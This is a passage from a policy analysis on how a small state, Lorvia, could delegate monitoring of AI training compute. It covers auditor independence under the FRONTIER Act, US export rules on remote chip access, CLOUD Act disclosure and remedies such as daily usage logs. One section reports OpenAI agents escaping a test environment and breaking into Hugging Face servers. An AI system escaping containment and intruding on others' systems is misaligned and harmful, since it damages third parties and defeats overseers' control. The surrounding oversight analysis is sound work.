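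An assessor who collects such records also becomes a target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses. It restricts its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to unreleased models by code names (METR, 2026). This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can check an assessment before publication. An auditor working for ten small states would hold the training records of rival developers, which would probably interest foreign intelligence services.

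### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Much of what METR learned at Anthropic came from talking to people who worked there. Events at OpenAI may have made such conversations riskier. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

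On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied in an open letter on 8 October that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The researchers had taken part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

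*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

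The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and both sides could be partly right. An employee can have a duty to speak to an assessor and still share more than the rules allow, especially if the rules are unclear about what an assessor may hear. The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is true, METR will find it harder to get information at OpenAI, whoever was at fault.

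Lorvia could pass a law that says giving relevant information to an accredited auditor is never a breach of confidentiality, and that makes it illegal to dismiss someone for doing so. This would protect technicians at the data centres in Lorvia, but the engineers who know what a training run was for probably work at the developer's headquarters abroad, where the law would not apply. An auditor in Lorvia would therefore have to rely more on billing records and power readings than METR does.

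### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest AI developers to undergo outside assessment. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance lists five original co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

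The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by shifting compute to those stages. Each tier of developer also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
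|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed assessor |

The yearly compliance auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own risk plan. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer therefore couldn't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it could still hire a different auditor the next year, which would put the auditor under the same pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's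 unclear whether an auditor may sell the developer other services, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

An independent verification organization (IVO) has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's plan and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risks. At least every six months, an IVO must send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The ban on mutual financial interests doesn't cover IVOs. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which must require them to disclose their funding.

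To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO seriously departs from that plan or loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

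This last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to look for problems. It may also lead it to over-report, as Takáts predicted banks would, because an IVO can protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of.

The bill sets fines for developers but not for IVOs. It also protects an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. F in the earlier inequality would therefore be close to zero, and only the loss of other business would deter a false report. Suppose an IVO has three clients of equal value and would lose one by reporting honestly. A false report would put the other two at risk, so a purely selfish IVO would report honestly only if the chance of detection were at least 50 percent. With 21 clients, the threshold would be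 5 percent.

No IVO is likely to have 21 clients. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, so its drafters were evidently worried about the market too.

Other parts of the bill deal better with the problems METR had at Anthropic. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access. Developers could still redact trade secrets from the public report, so readers might see no more than they did in November. But the Under Secretary could demand the full report and the supporting evidence. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This amounts to a back-check,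 although the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it.

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days, and for longer after a formal finding. For comparison, Microsoft took 50 days to cut off services after the *Guardian*'s article about the Israeli military. A referral within three days could still interrupt a training run that takes several weeks, but the 72 hours start only when the IVO reaches its conclusion.

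Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Such records would matter even more to Lorvia, whose auditors may arrive months after a training run has ended.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

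### Anthropic's draft, state laws and the EU code

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the government but would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act before any court hearing. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

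A government that licenses evaluators can refuse or withdraw a licence, while registration only lets it know who they are. An evaluator that doesn't need a licence risks only its reputation by being lenient, and some developers might prefer a lenient evaluator. Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators depends on licences for this reason (Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer). The best argument for registration is that it is faster. Few organisations can assess advanced AI, and the EU's experience with medical devices suggests that strict licensing could leave too few evaluators.

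The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes it targets. States could not impose new audit duties on developers in this area. In return, a state's attorney general could choose to receive the IVOs' reports, challenge redactions as too broad and sue developers for penalties. Illinois would lose its own audits but could get the results of better-funded ones and act on them.

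In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They need not do so if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason not to search very hard. A company may also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

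The AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger tool than the code. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break the rules for these models. Small member states don't have to supervise the models themselves.

### Public and private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the audits most important to safety, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive, the risks are high, and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. They could also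 handle governance and security audits, which they could do more efficiently because they already do similar work in other industries.

In Lorvia, this division would let a private firm check bills against chip-hours, while public inspectors read training code or examined a suspicious run. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for auditing. Lorvia has four officials, so its public inspectors would have to come from another country or an international body.

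Supporters of private assessors expect them to hire experts and develop methods faster. Fathom (2026), an American organisation that campaigns for licensed verifiers, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes AI auditing but does no audits itself, published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which grades audits on four levels of assurance. Current outside testing of AI companies resembles the lowest level, and the highest would be reliable enough to support an international agreement.

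METR's work supports arguments both for and against relying on private auditors. METR, a small private organisation, revealed that Anthropic, a leading developer, had been less sure about its pace of progress in private than in its public report. But METR had access because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence before publication. A public body with legal powers could have demanded access and kept the evidence on file.

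A government assessor isn't necessarily independent either. It may want to protect a national champion, or its minister may not want to hear that a domestic company has broken the rules. The distinction between public and private assessors is also becoming less sharp, since governments already pay for part of METR's work. For Lorvia, who appoints the assessor and who receives the evidence may matter more than whether the assessor is public or private.

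### Relying on another country's licensed auditors

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Lorvia might save itself a lot of work by accepting American IVOs. But an IVO licence certifies skill at judging how a known developer manages risk. A company that trained a model in secret would not register as a developer or hire an IVO, and the bill does not require cloud providers to look for such companies. An IVO might still come across an undeclared training run in the records of a company it was already assessing, such as the kind of compute data METR saw at Anthropic.

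Many of the training runs that interest Lorvia would also fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Its largest data centre, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about 146 days to reach that threshold. A treaty threshold of 10^25 would cover a run of 15 days on the same chips. The Under Secretary could raise the American threshold but not lower it, so the gap between the two thresholds could only grow unless Congress changed the law. Even a developer above the American threshold would need an IVO only if it also met the revenue and spending tests for the top tier.

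Lorvia would have no right to the results either. IVOs report to the developer and the American government, and the bill exempts the reports from the US freedom of information law. Illinois could opt in, but Lorvia could not. The public version would probably leave out the compute figures as trade secrets.

A more realistic plan is for Lorvia to treat the American licence as evidence of competence and then hire the IVO directly. The contract would set a different task, such as checking the declared compute of every large run, and Lorvia's own law would give the auditor access to the data centres. The auditor would send its full report to Lorvia. Lorvia would still have to find out whether the auditor could reconcile usage logs and judge whether it was independent of the American government, since licensing covers only independence from the AI industry.

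An IVO stands to lose valuable American business if the Under Secretary revokes its licence, but the bill does not make a false report to a foreign government grounds for revocation. For the threat of revocation to deter false reports to Lorvia, the two governments would have to agree that an auditor proven to have filed a false report in one country loses its licence in both.

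## The provider's home government: laws and incidents

Lorvia may be able to choose among auditors from several countries, but nearly every large cloud provider is American or Chinese. A provider's loyalty to its home government can harm Lorvia only when that government and Lorvia want different things. Several recent laws and incidents suggest what happens in that case.

### Where the chips are and whose companies run them

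In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed where customers could rent AI chips from six leading cloud companies in October 2023. Three of the companies are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). Each sells computing by region, a group of connected data centres near one city. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately, and 101 of them offered chips suitable for AI.

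| Location | Cloud regions | With AI chips | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| The other 37 | 124 | 52 | 21 | 1 |

The A100 was Nvidia's leading chip from 2020 until the H100 succeeded it in 2023. Lehdonvirta and colleagues use "Compute North" for countries with chips good enough for developing AI, and "Compute South" for those with older chips, better suited to running finished models. Most countries had no cloud region.

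In the census, American or Chinese companies ran all 52 AI regions outside the United States and China, but only because the researchers counted just six companies, all American or Chinese. They chose these six because together they supply most of the public cloud market in every part of the world. The census leaves out smaller providers, private clusters and Google's own AI chips. It also counts regions rather than chips, because providers treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. The researchers interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, and none would or could give that number, which Lorvia would need for its register.

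The locations have changed since 2023. In the census, Malaysia had a single region, with chips designed in 2017. By November 2026 it had approved 117 data-centre projects. Megaspeed, one of the biggest buyers of chips for Malaysia, was not among the six companies. The dependence on two countries has changed less. In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported, based on newer data from the Oxford group, that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 percent of the AI data centres that other organisations could use.

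Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states with chips on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI than states without them. That is probably true, but the United States increasingly writes rules for those chips too.

### How Washington has used providers

The US Commerce Department's January 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have given American cloud providers 15 days to report a foreign customer who was training a large model with dangerous capabilities. Providers would also have had to certify their identity checks every year. The proposal did not provide for sharing these reports or certifications with the country hosting the data centre.

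The department does not appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025, but left in place an earlier order that called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the same customers through chip exports. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, which would have given most countries a quota of chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country, which a government could double by giving the United States certain assurances. Lorvia's 28,000 chips would have fitted within the quota.

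The Diffusion Rule also created a favoured status for data-centre companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The status would have made it easier for a company to build abroad, within limits on how much of its computing power it placed there. Two neighbouring data centres in Lorvia could therefore have faced different rules because their owners were based in different countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

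A January 2026 rule made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, to buyers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security required the buyer to run KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant also had to give the agency a list of remote users from China and seven other places, and a private laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. So even the United States, which has many engineers, delegates some of this work. The easier treatment covered only direct shipments, and the rule kept a presumption of denial for chips of this class re-exported to China from a third country (Federal Register, 2026).

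### The rule of 19 November 2026

The American export-control agency had held since 2009 that renting out a chip through the cloud did not count as exporting it, and it confirmed this position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

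The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this exception. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it starts to serve such customers on that scale. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

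"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

All three of Lorvia's data centres are much larger than this. But the American limit applies to the size of the machine, however long it runs, so a customer could stay just below it and still break a treaty that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to reach 10^25.

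Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share work and copy data as a single system. That should stop one provider from splitting a large customer's chips among its own sites. If a customer rented 700 chips from each of Lorvia's three unrelated providers, it would have 2,100 chips, nearly three times the limit, but the three sites would not obviously count as linked.

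Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including whether people in the countries concerned directly or indirectly own or control them. Lorvia needs the same information to identify who is behind shell companies, and it could ask providers for their findings. But the American rule classifies customers by nationality. A Chinese-owned company that rented 1,000 H100s for 90 days would come under the rule, although at 40 percent of peak speed it could reach only about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An American developer with 15,000 of the same chips would reach 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period, several times the EU's threshold, without coming under this part of the rule.

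Providers also have to follow American definitions of ownership as they change. A separate rule would extend trade restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms those companies own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. Lorvia should write its own definition of a beneficial owner, because otherwise a decision in Washington could change what its monitors look for.

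Data centres that already served the affected customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Lorvia has no part in that decision, though it could lose a major tenant as a result. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge.

Nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because of the risk that the chips will be diverted. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. If Lorvia were added, a local cloud company would have to wait for a licence that its American competitor did not need, making it harder for Lorvia to build up a provider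 that answered only to Lorvian law.

Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. This threat gives a careless host a reason to start monitoring, but it could also discourage honest reporting. Suppose Lorvia discovers that a Chinese-owned developer has been training a model there without an American licence, and reports the run to its treaty partners. If the United States is one of them, it could use the report as evidence that Lorvia had tolerated evasion, in which case Lorvia would have been safer not looking. An agreement could reduce this problem by barring members from using a state's own reports to punish it under other laws.

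### What the host government learns

Twelve days after the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for the names of the companies and data-centre operators so that Malaysia could keep its own register and see whether anyone shipped the chips elsewhere, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules without proper records.

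The admission is surprising because journalists had used Malaysia's own trade records to find Megaspeed's imports. Most likely, the records exist but nobody has turned them into a list of chip owners. An importer may be a freight company or a server maker rather than the chips' owner, and one customs entry may cover thousands of chips inside finished machines. Malaysia's problem may therefore be partly how it organises its records, and Lorvia could avoid this by recording the final owner of every large shipment from the start.

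The American reports would help a host country, but it has no obvious right to them. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the reports, and the rule's official summary does not mention a copy for the country where the chips end up. American export law also generally keeps licensing information confidential unless the government decides releasing it is in the national interest. Even a list of buyers would not show Malaysia who was renting the chips.

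Malaysia has meanwhile been helping the United States enforce some of its AI chip restrictions. On 18 November the minister said the government would notify the 117 approved projects once Washington officially sent its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). By 1 December the government had asked data centres to follow the new rules and stop dealing with the blacklisted Megaspeed companies. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would not accept conditions preventing China from investing in Malaysia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). An American provider in Malaysia could therefore face a customer that the Malaysian government welcomes but the US government does not.

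Malaysia has far more officials than Lorvia and still had to ask a foreign government who was importing chips. Lorvia could avoid having to ask by requiring every data-centre operator, as a condition of its permit, to send Lorvia a same-day copy of any report it makes to a foreign government about chips or customers in Lorvia. American confidentiality rules for licensing files restrict officials and would not normally prevent a company from sharing its own information. The home government could still object in a particular case, but Lorvia would then at least know that a report existed.

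### Disclosure to the home government

A provider may also have to tell its home government things that Lorvia would prefer to keep private. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud and communications companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, wherever the data are stored. This covers both customers' files and records about customers. An American investigator can often obtain a customer's name, address, type of service and means of payment with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's prior approval. Those records include much of what a KYC check collects.

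In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French consent. He said he could not, but that Microsoft had never done so. He was describing a limit that applies to any company's promise, since a lawful order can override it.

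The law gives a provider only a narrow way to object when an order conflicts with foreign law. The provider can ask a court to cancel the order if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. This procedure covers the contents of communications, whereas Lorvia's monitoring would mostly produce records about the customer, such as names and chip-hours. Courts can weigh foreign law in other cases too, but the statute gives them less guidance.

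If the provider's home government sees the usage records before Lorvia does, it might have time to prevent an honest report. That is a greater danger than disclosure itself, which would not make the provider's report to Lorvia false. If the United States belonged to the agreement, it would eventually see Lorvia's findings anyway.

### Orders to keep silent

American courts regularly forbid providers to tell customers that the government has asked for their data. When Microsoft challenged this practice in 2016, it counted 2,576 secrecy orders in 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. The Justice Department changed its policy in 2017 to limit most orders to one year, and Microsoft dropped the case. These orders concerned criminal investigations and required Microsoft to keep the requests secret from customers, but they did not require it to deceive a foreign regulator.

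No public case shows a home government ordering a cloud provider to omit a training run from a report. Such an order would probably be secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none exists. The American statute that protects stored communications restricts giving their contents to foreign governments, but it generally lets a provider share other customer records with them. An American company could therefore usually give Lorvia a customer's name and chip-hours. It could not do so if the work was classified, and the runs a government most wants to hide are likely to be military or intelligence work.

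Chinese law imposes a broader duty of secrecy. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. The article applies "in accordance with law", and lawyers disagree about its scope, especially for subsidiaries abroad. Huawei has relied on a legal opinion that the government can't use the article to make companies install backdoors in their equipment. An order to say nothing about a customer would demand much less of a company, and the article's wording supports such an order more clearly.

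China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits anyone from giving a foreign court or law-enforcement agency data stored in China without official permission. If a Chinese provider stored logs from its data centre in Lorvia on servers in Shanghai, Lorvia's investigators might have to ask Beijing for them. Lorvia can largely avoid this by requiring the provider to store the logs in Lorvia. China's government also said in a 2020 initiative on data security that states should not use companies to obtain data located in other countries without those countries' permission. This principle would help Lorvia, but the initiative is not binding.

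In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites or apps. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. These controls would not normally stop a provider from counting chip-hours, but they might limit a foreign auditor's access to the training code for a restricted model if Chinese officials treated showing the code to a foreigner as an export.

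### Cutting off a customer

Governments have had more visible effects on whom companies serve. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court as a whole. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

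The two accounts are compatible because one concerns a person and the other an institution. The Netherlands hosts the court and supports its work, but an American company had to take account of an American sanction. Lorvia's position would be worse if its monitoring office used the cloud of the company it monitored, because the home government could then interrupt both the inspection and the office's email by sanctioning an official. Lorvia should keep its monitoring records and correspondence on a system that none of the monitored companies runs.

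On 22 July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, from its email and other Microsoft services. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara four days earlier. Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on its own reading of EU sanctions, although neither American nor Indian law required it to stop service, and took the matter to the Delhi High Court. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking to the EU about keeping the service running.

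In this case the pressure came from a third government with power over much of Microsoft's business, not from Microsoft's home government or the customer's. Lorvia therefore can't tell which governments a provider might obey just by looking up its headquarters. The quick restoration suggests that a host country's courts can matter, although Microsoft may have had other reasons, and India is a far more important market than Lorvia. Eight days without usage reports would also be a serious gap in monitoring, because the 20,000 chips in Lorvia's largest data centre could do about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time at 40 percent of peak speed.

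A cut-off is easier to detect than a false report because the customer complains. Lorvia's officials will notice the next day if a provider stops sending reports, but they may never notice if it leaves out one customer and reports the rest. The two incidents therefore show that foreign governments can change a provider's conduct within days, but they don't show how often a foreign government has made a provider lie.

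### When the two governments agree

Lorvia and the provider's home government will often want the same thing. American officials want providers to identify their customers' real owners, and so does Lorvia. In October 2025 Senator Cotton, a Republican, urged the Commerce Department to share information with Malaysia and help it screen the owners of new data centres (Cotton 2025). He also suggested working with companies on software to make chips harder to divert, and clearing chips with that software through customs faster. Such an arrangement could give a small state tools and training that it could not afford on its own.

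The threat of losing its chip supply could make an American provider more honest about a Chinese-owned customer, but not about one that Washington wants to protect, as the earlier model of a monitor with two masters predicted. Lorvia should therefore concentrate its audits on customers close to the provider's home government.

Providers sometimes resist government demands. In 2013 American investigators demanded a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which let investigators demand data that American providers stored abroad. Microsoft supported the law because it wanted clear rules. The case shows that a large company will fight its own government for years, and that the government can change the law if it loses.

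In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise is useful because it is public, so Microsoft would find it embarrassing to comply quietly. But it doesn't cover orders to withhold reports, and it doesn't cover Lorvia if Lorvia is outside Europe. A lawsuit would also probably take longer than a training run.

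### Which remedies protect a monitoring report

Companies and governments have developed several ways to limit a foreign government's power over a cloud provider. Most protect the data customers store in the cloud. A monitoring report is different, because the provider creates it from its own records, and Lorvia needs it to be true as well as private.

If a customer holds the only encryption key to its files, the provider can give an investigator only encrypted data. But customer-held keys don't hide chip-hours or payments from the provider's home government, or stop the provider from leaving the customer out of a report. They are useful for Lorvia's own archive of finished reports and audit files, if Lorvia stores it in a commercial cloud.

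A local operator offers more protection. France's SecNumCloud label, for instance, sets security standards for cloud services and caps non-EU ownership at 24 percent for any one shareholder and 39 percent in total. Some providers that seek the label sell American technology through a French company. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, offers Google's cloud. If a Lorvian company kept the usage logs and the American supplier could not reach them, an American order to the supplier would yield little information.

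The local operator would still depend on American chips and software updates. The November rule covers advanced American-controlled chips wherever they are and whoever owns them, and Morrison Foerster notes that it still applies when the chips are built into a foreign product. The US government could therefore threaten the operator's supply even if it could not demand its records. Local ownership would also replace a foreign provider's divided loyalty with pressure from Lorvia's own ministers, who may not want their treaty partners to hear bad news. The partners could limit that pressure by inspecting the operator themselves.

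Governments can also give each other assurances. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under a binding agreement between the two companies that included assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The agreement covered areas such as security, export controls and customer checks, and the *New York Times* reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The arrangement shows that two governments can settle in advance how a foreign provider should run a sensitive data centre. But its main purpose was to reassure the American government that American technology would be safe in the Emirates. The doubled quotas under the Diffusion Rule would also have involved the host making promises to the United States.

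Lorvia needs the home government to promise that it won't punish or forbid accurate reports. CLOUD Act agreements are a partial precedent, because in them the United States allows American providers to answer orders from a foreign government. But the agreements cover only serious crime, and the foreign government may not target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. If Lorvia's agreement copied that restriction on targets, the providers could report all developers except American ones.

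The table compares these remedies with two measures that Lorvia could take without anyone's permission. The ratings are judgements, not test results.

| Remedy | Protects stored data | Keeps usage records from the home government | Helps to keep reports true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys | Yes, if the provider never has the key | No | No |
| Independent local operator | Mostly | Mostly, if the logs stay local | Yes, against most foreign orders |
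| Provider's promise to go to court | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if it covers reports |
| Assurance from the home government | If the text says so | If the text says so | Yes, if the government keeps it |
| Usage logs sent to Lorvia every day | No | No | Yes, against later changes |
| Electricity meter that Lorvia controls | No | No | Yes, against hidden computing |

Daily logs would leave a home government little time to intervene. If its order arrived in the third week of a run, Lorvia would already have the logs from the first two weeks. The provider could still disguise the customer from the start, for example by recording the customer's work as its own.

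The meter would reveal a different kind of omission. If a provider hid a customer who was using 5,000 H100s at full power, the chips alone would draw about 84,000 kilowatt-hours a day not accounted for by any reported customer, a quarter of what all the chips in Lorvia's largest data centre can use. But if the provider reported the chip-hours under a false name, the total would match the electricity bill, and only an auditor who examined the customer would have a chance of discovering the deception. This inspection is where Lorvia most needs an auditor from a country with no stake in the result.

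Some internet companies used to publish a regular statement that they had received no secret government orders, and would stop publishing it if they received one. Lorvia could similarly require the provider to certify with every monthly report that no government had restricted the report's contents. If the certifications stopped, Lorvia would know to send an auditor, although it wouldn't know which customer to examine. American courts have not settled whether the government could force a company to keep making such a statement after it had become false. A provider under enough pressure might also do so without being legally forced to.

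A home government will probably insist on some right to keep secrets. When the United States accepted wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, it reserved the right to exclude activities of direct importance to its national security. A similar exception in an AI agreement would do less harm if the provider reported the withheld chip-hours as a separate entry, without naming the customer. If 5,000 H100s were missing from the named accounts for 90 days, Lorvia could tell its partners that the entry might conceal a training run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the partners could raise this with the government that had asked for secrecy.

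## What delegation saves, what supervision costs, and the alternatives

A small state delegates monitoring partly to save money, but back-checks, meters and locally stored logs all add costs. How much it saves depends on what a government would pay for the same work and how much of the cost delegation only shifts to others.

### What public expertise costs

No government runs an inspectorate for training compute, so the closest comparisons are public bodies with some of the same skills. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $89 million. That is at most £660,000 per technical employee, although the money also covers other staff and research grants. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in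 The Star. The British institute mostly tests models. It has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models, so its expertise is rather different from what Lorvia needs.

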